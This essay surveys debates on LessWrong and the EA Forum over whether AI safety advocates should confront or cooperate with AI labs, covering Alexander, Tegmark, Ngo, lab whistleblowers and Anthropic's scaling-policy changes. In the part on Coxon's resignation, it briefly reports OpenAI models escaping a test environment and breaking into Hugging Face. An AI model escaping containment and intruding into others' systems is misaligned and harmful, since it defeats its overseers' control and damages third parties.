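# The LessWrong and EA Forum debate on confronting or cooperating with AI labs

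## How did AI safety advocates come to be tied to the labs they criticise?

Some people who study artificial intelligence think it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, because nobody yet knows how to make a system far more capable than people reliably do what people want. Since 2023, many of them have argued on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, about how to treat the AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One side favours confrontation through open criticism, protest, public resignation and even moral stigma against AI developers, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller has urged. The other favours cooperation by taking jobs, board seats or advisory roles at a lab, or at least keeping criticism private. The argument continued through the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023,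 when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

What makes it awkward is that the advocates are not strangers to the labs. They helped to start them.

### The two forums, and what karma measures

LessWrong is the older forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote about 700 blog posts on reasoning between 2006 and 2009, then founded the site for readers who liked them. Its stated subject is rationality, meaning habits of thought that more often lead to true beliefs and good decisions, and its regulars call themselves rationalists. AI was part of the site's purpose from the start, because Yudkowsky hoped that people who reasoned better would think better about AI. The team that maintains LessWrong today does so mainly because it wants powerful AI to turn out well. Anyone can register, but moderators check each newcomer's first contribution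 and hold new users who write about AI to a higher standard. Contributors include independent researchers, programmers, campaigners and lab employees.

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) belongs to a neighbouring movement, effective altruism. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes effective altruism as both a philosophy, "using reason and evidence to do the most good", and the network of people who take it seriously. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the forum so that users can discuss ideas and coordinate projects, according to *How to use the Forum (intro)* (Lizka, 2022). They discuss global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. Justen traces today's AI safety network to Yudkowsky's circle and to Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that grew up alongside effective altruism. The rationalists and the effective altruists overlap so much that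 people in either group tend to speak of "the community".

Each post and comment on the forums has a karma score, which is the votes for it minus the votes against. Some users' votes count for more than others', so the score is not a simple poll, though people sometimes quote it as one. An ordinary vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which the user casts by holding the button down, gains weight as the user's own karma rises. On the scale published by jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors, it is worth 1 point from a new account, 6 at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at half a million. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same scale. Ten users with 10,000 karma each can therefore raise a post's score by 90 points with strong votes, as much as 90 new accounts could.

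In *Revisiting the karma system*, one user objected that the most active members, who are probably already the most committed effective altruists, get the heaviest votes. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a commenter whose strong vote was worth nine points observed that someone with 100 karma could influence the totals more than the commenter did by casting strong votes more often.

An upvote on a post does not mean that the voter agrees with it. LessWrong advises users to upvote whatever they want to see more of, and the EA Forum treats a vote on a post as a signal of what others would find useful to read. Comments have a separate tally for agreement and disagreement, which on the EA Forum does not affect karma. A high score on a post attacking OpenAI therefore shows that active users thought it worth reading. The score does not measure how many AI researchers, or even forum readers,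 share the post's view.

### Founders, funders and friends

Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and his essays are part of LessWrong's recommended reading. In August 2022 he wrote that the ties began when people worried about AI safety started the leading AI companies for safety reasons.

DeepMind was the first of these labs. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses human minds. Another, Demis Hassabis, has talked of pausing as superintelligence approaches so that the world's best mathematicians can examine the systems. Alexander guessed that the founders hoped to avoid a race by gathering the talent in one careful company. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped to connect the company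 with Thiel, a technology investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety work, also invested, though less than some accounts imply. Correcting a LessWrong post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent.

OpenAI followed, and the press presented it as Elon Musk's attempt to stop AI from destroying the world. Alexander admitted that he could not quite reconstruct the reasoning behind it, since a second company made a race with DeepMind more likely. Then some of OpenAI's own safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they billed as even more careful. It raised $580 million, by Alexander's account mostly from rationalists and effective altruists convinced by the safety pitch.

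Staff went to the labs, as money had. By 2022 two of the biggest AI safety teams in the world worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers service, listed lab vacancies on its job board, a practice others in the community later disputed. Advocates who criticised a lab were therefore often criticising a friend's employer or a place where they might want to work. A commenter on a thread in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, by the former OpenAI researcher, remarked that some people in effective altruism hesitate even to point out a conflict of interest in public, for fear of looking like troublemakers. This is one person's impression, but reluctance of this kind would not show up in forum posts.

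### The "fossil fuel community"

Alexander asked his readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to the same "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace would work on "fossil fuel safety", and they would all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI really was like this. In the field, "capabilities" means research that makes AI systems more powerful. The question he heard most often about AI safety was why its advocates accepted this arrangement, when they could frown on friends who took capabilities jobs or lobby for rules burdensome enough to hamstring the industry.

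Alexander hesitated mainly because he thought a campaign to shame AI companies would work only on people who could feel shame. It would hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic most, because their staff mixed with safety advocates and took the arguments seriously. If those three slowed down, he argued, companies that cared less, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He said that he had made the dates up, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of safety research might change the answer. His argument therefore depends on how long a campaign could delay superintelligence and how much worse the new leading company would be, and he had no estimate of either.

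He also listed what advocates would lose by fighting the labs. The labs funded safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work, but attacking their profession might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies were also at least listening to proposals, and one group he knew of was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results. He found the case for "betraying" the labs "pretty slim" in light of these potential losses.

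Alexander described a set of favours and friendships rather than the bargain that word implies. The labs had not promised to slow down or to stop at any particular point. He was also uneasy about the truce, and thought it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic became the sort of company it had warned about. He was willing to accept heavy regulation, even a rule that let only three big companies do the research, provided they did it slowly. When he asked AI policy specialists what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it.

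### The two arguments, premise by premise

Advocates seldom set out either case in full. Spelled out, the argument for cooperation goes like this:

1. A few labs make the decisions that matter most for whether advanced AI is safe.
2. Advocates who have access to those labs, as employees, advisers or trusted colleagues, change some of the decisions for the better.
3. Public attack ends that access, or greatly reduces it.
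4. What an attack gains, in delay, regulation or public concern, is worth less than what it loses.

Therefore advocates should keep up working relations and press their criticism in private.

Most people on both sides would grant the premise about who decides, although it weakens as governments take a larger part. The claim about access is harder to establish than it looks, because it requires showing that a lab acts differently from how it would have acted without its safety researchers, not only that they do good work there. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), a piece of journalism on the movement's strategy, credits researchers inside the labs with winning a significant share of computing power for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This changed how computing power was allocated, but it does not show that any lab built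 or released its models more slowly.

The argument for confrontation begins by denying that access achieves much:

1. Years of access have changed little in what the labs build or how fast they build it.
2. Advocates who work with the labs, or keep quiet about them, lend them a credibility they have not earned.
3. Only pressure from outside, through law, public opinion, protest or public resignations, alters the labs' conduct.

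Therefore advocates should criticise the labs openly, even if it costs them their access.

The worry about credibility is about safety-washing, which means using safety work or safety language to make a lab look more responsible than it is. Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned long ago not to let industry set the narrative. He complained that some safety advocates still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all are in the same race. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had concluded that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that protesters have to come back every day and be "actually annoying".

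The word "only" is the weak point in this argument, and its defenders could drop it, since they just need to show that outside pressure moves the labs more than access does. But they also need to show that a small and rather bookish community can produce such pressure by speaking up, which the three premises leave out. Access and pressure can also work together. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes the British abolitionists as his model, and their campaign combined lobbying of lawmakers with growing popular support. An employee who resigns and explains why uses both access and pressure.

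The factual disagreement is therefore narrower than the debate's tone suggests. It concerns how much insiders have changed, how labs treat their critics, and whether criticism ever leads a lab to do something it would otherwise have avoided.

### Tegmark's two camps

By the autumn of 2025, some advocates wanted the community to stop talking as though it had a single aim. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark (2025), an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making group, proposed dividing it into two camps. He put people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" in Camp A. They typically believe that superintelligence is coming anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B believes that nobody should race, because the result may be uncontrollable,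 tyrannical or fatal. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding standards like those for medicines.

Tegmark used two public statements as his test. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all signed the 2023 statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. In 2025 Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US labs to sign a call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and none did. He did not claim that people's employers determine their position. Someone at one of the top companies had told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing. An OpenAI employee replied on LessWrong that nobody at the company needed to worry, saying they knew of no pushback against colleagues who had backed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. These two accounts are not enough to establish how free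 lab staff are to speak. Tegmark suggested that employees could promise to sign once a certain number of their colleagues had.

Many people who replied to Tegmark on LessWrong fitted neither description. One wanted advocates to try for global coordination while also preparing for a rushed world, and thought that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Another agreed that nobody should race, but thought the race would be extremely hard to stop. A third had given up on building AI "before someone evil" does and supported Camp B, but still worked on alignment because they expected Camp B to fail. The OpenAI employee favoured regulation but opposed the statement because they thought it was too vague to turn into law and likely to drive development into secrecy.

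Others objected more to the question than to the categories. One commenter wrote that asking people which side they are on helps create the sides. A defender replied that the word "safety" had obscured a real conflict between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who do not. Both can be right, since a vague common label hides disagreement and a label for each faction can make people slower to change their minds.

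The LessWrong reply *Plan 1 and Plan 2* divided the work differently. Plan 1 is to win international agreement to stop the race, and Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on one and still want the other to succeed. The author, a pessimist about alignment, believed that Plan 2 gets far more money, so even people who put more hope in Plan 2 might do more good by giving an extra dollar to Plan 1, though the post has no figures for either. The author feared that Tegmark's question would push sincere people working on Plan 2 closer to colleagues who are mainly after status and have talked themselves into racing. A commenter objected that the plans do conflict in one way, because people who have given up on stopping the race gain a reason to run faster so that the more careful developer wins.

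Neither scheme covers how to treat a lab. Someone in Camp B can work at Anthropic and argue there for a halt, and an outsider who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can still attack OpenAI for breaking its promises.

The brief discussion on the EA Forum was about who held power in effective altruism. One reader concluded with dismay that Camp A had most of the money and influence. Another pointed to a poll of forum users with 39 votes, in which 13 percent wanted such AI never built, 26 percent wanted a pause now, 21 percent wanted a pause if some threshold was crossed, and 5 percent wanted to speed up in a safe American lab. The first reader was glad to hear this but did not change their mind, because no large donor had voted, nor had anyone from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours. The reader thought investments in Anthropic had corrupted the judgement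 of these people.

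## What does public confrontation cost, and what does it achieve?

### The board crisis and the call for pushback

Some of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 were people the community considered members. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, employees threatened to quit en masse, and well-known people campaigned for him on Twitter. Altman returned within days, and the safety advocates who had opposed him left the board.

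A post on the EA Forum soon afterwards proposed "gentle pushback" against OpenAI, preferably against Altman himself. Its author thought the community had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade winning OpenAI's goodwill, in the belief that board seats would bring influence. Advocates had even avoided useful projects for fear of looking hostile, and now the seats were gone. Everyone who got their way that week had been willing to use some coercion, which the author thought was partly why they had a say.

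The author suggested organizing an open letter with prominent signatories, publishing an investigation of the allegations against Altman, and giving government officials some encouragement to look harder at OpenAI and Microsoft. The author also proposed having an awkward but friendly conversation with friends at OpenAI who had signed the staff letter against the board without waiting to hear why it had acted. The author wanted to keep those friendships and continue cooperating most of the time.

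One commenter feared that advocates would lose again. They argued that Altman was an experienced political operator who had just outmaneuvered two senior effective altruists, so it would be wiser to pick easier fights first. They also thought some of the proposals weren't gentle at all, and that the community should admit it if it meant to be aggressive. Another commenter replied that the directors had lost inside a company full of people whose money or careers depended on going faster. They said ambitious politicians have different incentives, and that the public seemed to be growing more supportive of regulation.

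That reply is partly persuasive, because the crisis was a poor test of public confrontation. The directors used a legal power they held through cooperation, and they told the public very little about their reasons. Nobody had tried a campaign in which the organizers explained their reasons, though it might have failed too.

The fear of losing allies inside the labs came up again in an EA Forum debate about a plan to support lawsuits against AI companies, such as suits by artists whose work the companies had used. An opponent expected the suits to be only a minor nuisance to the companies, but to convince sympathetic insiders that advocates were acting in bad faith. The plan's defender pointed to animal welfare groups, which negotiate with companies while increasing public pressure on them. The defender wrote that if a community won't oppose company leaders for fear of losing their support,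 it has already accepted that the leaders hold the power. The opponent conceded that advocates had relied too much on working from inside and wanted them to use public pressure as well, but still opposed the lawsuits.

Critics of Conjecture, a London AI safety company known for attacking the larger labs, worried that an adversarial style could make its staff defend positions instead of examining them, and could eventually lead outsiders to ignore the company. One critic also cited the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when many people could each take a risky step alone, the one who takes it tends to be whoever has overestimated its benefits most. This is a reason for a small, unusually pessimistic group to check its views with others before it attacks anyone, though it applies equally to a small group that decides to build a powerful AI.

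### Ngo's warning about power

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, offered a more general account of why advocates meet resistance. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and recruits students, some of them still at school. It favours people who share its worries in giving out jobs and grants. It also tries to keep some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from being public. Ngo did not think that advocates were selfish, or even that these strategies were mistaken, since nobody can get anything done without some power.

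He did think they went further than most advocacy groups. They judge actions by results, and power is an obvious means to almost any result. They feel great urgency, and many expect the rest of the world to act too late. They have also focused on a fairly uniform elite, partly because the movement is young and the risks are abstract.

Ngo's second claim was that the world defends itself against people who seek power, whatever their motives. Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere argument from a convenient one, and people often invent justifications afterwards, so outsiders sensibly look at who would end up with more control. His examples of the backlash were criticism of labs that withhold their models, suspicion of billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He warned against overreacting to bad publicity,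 since avoiding it is often worse than putting up with it. But the damage to reputation accumulates, and it encourages each side to treat the other as a hostile tribe.

The third claim was that the struggles would grow. As more people realised that control over AI is a form of power, people who are extremely good at winning power would try to get it, and strategies that depend on gaining control first would become harder to carry out.

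Ngo proposed two remedies, legitimacy and competence. To build legitimacy, advocates should inform the public and design ways to stop anyone, themselves included, from gaining too much power. On competence, he argued that AI will look less speculative as it improves, so whether a decision-maker will respond sensibly in a confusing crisis matters more than whether that person worries about AI today. He later added a point he thought might be the most important in practice. People who believe it is their job to ensure that things go well will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. These attempts backfire, which makes them more anxious and controlling. He advised them to make contributions that will help if the wider world cooperates.

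This does not rule out open criticism, which informs the public and so belongs with Ngo's first remedy. A board seat obtained through a donor's money, however, is close to the kind of influence he expected people to resent. The 2023 pushback post only partly meets his standard. An open letter that sets out its reasons should be fairly safe, but the author also wanted to show that advocates were a constituency with power, which is just what Ngo thought would provoke resistance. One reader of Ngo's post concluded instead that advocates should get better at winning power struggles.

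A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the post a score of zero without disputing its facts. The reviewer thought Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves socially by party and that the electoral system rewards the division. On this view, any subject that gets enough attention to produce laws will polarize however politely its advocates behave, and they can't do much about it without electoral reform.

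The polls of 2026 partly bear this out. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls, four of which give results by party. In January, 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In the three polls from September and October, the gap between the parties was 22 to 27 points. The pollsters asked different questions, which may explain some of the increase. In three of the four polls, most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. Politicians were further apart than voters. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and complained of "negative forces" raising the subject. Democrats used his resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign.

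### Why people at the labs keep quiet

In May 2024, after several departures from OpenAI, a LessWrong user called criticism of the labs "an under-incentivized public good", because everyone benefits from good criticism but the critic bears the consequences. People who hoped to work at a lab expected that a reputation for attacking labs would end their chances, and the user thought they were right. Much of the field's money came from the labs and from Open Philanthropy, which people saw as friendly to the labs. People came to see groups that openly criticised labs as "unilateralist" or "not serious". Employers and funders also looked for "good judgment", which was so subjective that it was safest to agree with senior people. The user had found it easier to assess the labs after spending time in London and Washington, away from the Bay Area.

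AI Lab Watch's author, whose project rates the labs on safety, disputed part of this. The author said senior people in the field had been overwhelmingly positive about the project, but admitted that those who disliked it might not have said so. The author agreed that people often keep quiet for fear of harming themselves or their organisations, but wanted them to think of the work as evaluation, which gives credit as well as blame. The first user answered that a detailed scorecard threatens a lab less than an attack on its whole approach, and that criticism had become less taboo over the past year. Both relied only on personal experience.

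Labs can discourage employees from speaking out without threatening to fire them. In September 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described media work as a "repeated game" with the employer. Someone who embarrasses the company may not get permission to speak next time, and communications departments often demand the right to edit podcasts. The researcher thought that only repeated defiance of instructions was likely to get anyone fired, and saw a greater danger that senior managers would come to see safety staff as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them. To some extent this had probably happened already, after the OpenAI board crisis and successive departures of safety staff. The researcher admitted that people who watched a recent interview might draw the wrong conclusions from what went unsaid, but considered this a real drawback worth accepting.

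The researcher was replying to a LessWrong post that asked for the opposite. Its two authors addressed people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, but who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a human mind can) to the present race. They urged these people to say so publicly, to press their employers to promise that nobody would suffer for it, and to tell the public if the employer refused. They also wanted the rest of the community to praise those who spoke up and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined a lab and kept quiet, which one reader considered a threat.

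They argued mainly that a company or country is unlikely to agree to stop unless it knows that others would stop too, and that insiders who hide their preference for stopping make agreement look less likely than it is. They did not ask anyone to stop competing while others continued. They pointed out that the United States had kept building nuclear warheads while signalling that it would rather reduce them by agreement.

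The DeepMind researcher doubted that a ban was "remotely politically tractable" and preferred to use their influence on things more likely to happen. They thought a few more names would add little when Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, had already spoken out, and would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees had joined him. Someone who had signed the 2023 open letter for a pause now thought it premature, and worried that early calls use up political will that might be needed later.

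A critic who had written a book arguing for a global halt disagreed. The critic said several elected officials had noticed that the labs talked about danger without asking anyone to stop them. The critic argued that even a dozen respected people speaking up at one lab would make it easier for their colleagues to do the same. If a lab would not allow it, the critic said, researchers should resign and say why, which would make news and free others to talk. Another participant, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete behind it. An Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities wrote in the thread that the world's approach to AI was incredibly reckless, and reported that saying so inside the company had few social consequences.

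### What followed Jacob Coxon's resignation

A year later, a resignation tested the critic's prediction. Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not dismiss it as fake, and that he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He also gave up money by leaving two months before his stock options would have become his, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit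 Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Preparation probably helped. The *Wall Street Journal* covered his resignation the same day, and a LessWrong commenter reasoned that, because such an article takes time, Coxon must have found an interested journalist first and timed his announcement to coincide with it. The commenter advised others planning to quit to do the same.

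Evan Hubinger, a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, replied in public that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His reply is the clearest effect of the resignation, because he was answering Coxon by name. Forum readers may already have known his opinion, though. In the 2025 argument, the critic had mentioned an Anthropic researcher called Evan, presumably Hubinger, who could say such things and stay at the company.

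Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, describes Anthropic employees writing in an internal chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then voiced their fears openly. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described efforts to organise through encrypted chats and private dinners, and some people in the industry had urged their executives to pause. So the critic was right that a resignation could lead others to speak out, at least when many colleagues already agreed.

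It is much harder to credit Coxon with what the companies did next. Four days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that he also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent access like that of its own risk-assessment teams, with the right to publish what they found. Amodei's stated reasons were a string of safety incidents and the growing ability of models to help build their successors, though the timing suggests Coxon may also have had some influence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) lists several earlier steps. Anthropic had called for a slowdown or suspension in June, Altman had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and more than 1,000 employees of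 AI companies, including Amodei, had petitioned the US government to help set the pace. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Coxon may have hastened Amodei's essay or won it more readers, but a plan to house outside evaluators permanently was probably under way before he quit.

Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. However, he already wanted AI regulation, and the bill would still have to be introduced and passed.

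Opinion polls don't cleanly measure the effect of public confrontation either. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from that September in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48 percent thought AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. A single poll can't show whether opinion had changed. Comparing the polls that Hendrix collected doesn't help much, because their questions differed. In January, Fox News found 59 percent worried about the pace of AI. Ten days after Coxon quit, CBS News found 55 percent in favor of slowing or stopping, and about a week later Quinnipiac found 77 percent. Quinnipiac had asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to agree to. Concern appears to have risen or fallen after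 Coxon quit depending on which two polls are compared.

Coxon attracted hostility. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained that many factions had scapegoated Coxon, using details of his account and his personal life. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he defended Coxon's sincerity and noted that many lab employees share Coxon's views. The public was not especially cynical either. Landymore reports that 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. Some advocates had feared that a public attack would turn other researchers against them, but there was little evidence of this in the first weeks after Coxon's. Any loss of access would take longer to show and might never become public.

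Coxon's resignation also achieved more than resignations usually do, so it is a poor guide to what the next one would achieve. A separate Fortune article (2026) noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributed his greater success to his reach and the political moment. He spoke weeks after AI systems had broken into other people's computers.

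### Refusing the work or leaving

Coxon's announcement set off an argument on LessWrong about whether he had chosen the best form of protest. One user pleaded with lab employees not to resign, and said they should instead openly refuse to do harmful work and see whether the company fired them. If the whole company was doing harm, the user argued, they should refuse to work at all until, for example, it stopped its training runs.

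The user thought a firing would make a better headline than a resignation, since the company would have punished someone for acting on conscience. Colleagues would lose trust in managers who presented themselves as thoughtful and then fired a respected person without negotiating. Someone who refused but stayed would also keep a job that might otherwise go to somebody with fewer scruples. They would take a new risk every day, which would make the protest harder to write off as a gesture. The user compared this with Daniel Kokotajlo, who, when he left OpenAI, gave up a lot of money by refusing to sign an agreement restricting what he could say.

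Most of the objections concerned how a lab would respond. Instead of firing someone for refusing, it could give them harmless work and wait for a mistake that made dismissal look reasonable, whereas people who resign choose when to leave. Refusal also suits some jobs better than others. An engineer can refuse a particular training run, but a safety researcher's tasks rarely look harmful, and a company could truthfully say that the researcher had stopped working. Several commenters asked which tasks counted as harmful.

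Outsiders can verify a resignation, too. A promise to stay, agitate and avoid bad projects is hard to check and easy to water down, so it gives the community less reason to trust the person making it. One commenter thought that respectable people who remain provide cover for the company even if they do nothing wrong. Another pointed out that former lab employees have founded many safety organisations, helped by the credibility their old jobs gave them.

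These objections are strongest against refusal as a way of reaching the public. Refusal may still be better than leaving as a way of changing a team's behaviour, and an employee who tries it first can usually resign later. Participants relied more on comparisons than on research. One claimed that refusing Covid vaccines and making employers do the firing had worked better than quitting. A sceptic wanted to see refusal compared with loud resignation in the tobacco or leaded petrol industries, but conceded that such cases might be hard to find. The thread's one first-hand example came from an early OpenAI employee who had decided on the first day not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, and had got away with it. But the employee already had a reputation in machine learning and a very relaxed first manager, and said the company's culture was different then.

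## Do working relations give advocates influence, or do labs exploit their goodwill?

### What the ties bought

Most advocates with access to a lab neither resign nor refuse work. The best evidence that their patience has worked is that the heads of the leading labs talk about human extinction at all.

A LessWrong commenter made this case in reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which Connor Leahy of Conjecture and his co-author Gabe published in October 2023. Leahy and Gabe had met many people who privately thought that AI development should stop but publicly backed only what seemed feasible. They called this lying, because it predictably misled others, and said that people did it to keep their ties with labs and look reasonable to politicians. As a result, they argued, anyone who asked for a halt was told that most safety advocates disagreed. Their newest example was the responsible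 scaling policy, in which a lab promises stronger safeguards as its models grow more capable. They said Amodei had used such policies to make a moratorium look extreme. They wrote that "the loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and that his scaling policies were serving as safety-washing.

The commenter answered that the labs had made Leahy's work far easier, since he regularly quoted their leaders on the danger. If Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia had led the field instead, the commenter argued, their leaders might have dismissed the risk as science fiction. Someone else objected that Leahy was comparing how the labs' leaders spoke with how the same people would speak if they were plain about the risk. That objection is fair, because having safety-minded people lead the field may well have helped campaigners, but it doesn't justify those people avoiding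 plain speech now.

The 2023 statement on extinction shows both the influence and the limits of working relations with labs. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, the organisers kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about remedies could sign. They first showed it to a few prominent experts, and from there it reached the labs, where some employees signed. But one of those experts, Geoffrey Hinton, had just left Google to speak more freely. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers wanted outsiders to impose restraint because they didn't think they could safely slow down alone.

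Few readers accepted the word "lying". One pointed out on the EA Forum that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that preference. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong dialogue, OliviaJ agreed that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. OliviaJ had once ranted in much the same way, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

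### OpenAI and the job board

By the summer of 2024, alignment researchers had left OpenAI in two waves. Several in the second wave said they no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence. The first wave had said little, possibly because OpenAI had been giving departing staff non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. The agreements became public in May 2024. By one account on LessWrong, people who even admitted to signing one could lose the whole value of their OpenAI shares. OpenAI backed down after the publicity, but people could no longer assume that a former employee's silence meant approval.

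A LessWrong author concluded that the careers service 80,000 Hours should take OpenAI off its job board. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours had recommended top labs as places to learn how to get things done, make contacts and earn a credential. As late as February 2024, one of its staff wrote that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best step for some readers. The LessWrong author accepted that a few people with a clear plan for resisting OpenAI's culture might do good there, but thought a public job board was a bad way to find them and that OpenAI could recruit its own security engineers.

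The head of the 80,000 Hours job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and had lost confidence that the company would put existential safety first. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. However, 80,000 Hours did not regard a listing as an endorsement. It aimed to list jobs where people could work on important problems or gain the skills to do so, including some at organisations whose missions the head of the board disliked.

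Critics replied that a listing looks like an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intends. One had heard of OpenAI pressing safety staff to make their work useful for products. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise for an environmental manager at BP, who might do real good while improving the company's image. A community organiser considered a boycott unless 80,000 Hours at least added warnings. This was a modest request, since 80,000 Hours shared much of the critics' opinion of OpenAI, and warnings would have told applicants about the concerns.

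### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI promising to be more careful, so the charges against it are mostly about promises. In November 2025, the safety advocate Mikhail Samin collected these charges in a long forum post arguing that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy. Anyone can check some of his evidence, but he inferred the rest or heard it from people he did not name.

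The strongest evidence comes from successive versions of Anthropic's own scaling policy. In October 2023 the company promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Later versions omitted this promise, and Samin found no mention of the change in the changelog. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each tier of danger before training models in the tier below. It dropped that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged this only in the changelog of a later version. In May 2025, a week before releasing the first model to need its third tier of protection, it decided that this tier's protections need not stop theft by employees with access to systems that handle the model's weights. Anthropic withdrew these promises before acting against them, which is not quite the same as breaking them, but outsiders can't rely much on promises that a company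 can quietly withdraw.

Anthropic also put non-disparagement agreements in some severance contracts, along with a ban on mentioning them. It announced that it was removing them in July 2024, only after Oliver Habryka had exposed the practice on LessWrong. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that signatories were free to disclose the agreements and regretted that some had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, who had signed one, contradicted him, saying that his agreement had very explicitly barred him from discussing it, though Anthropic had since released him.

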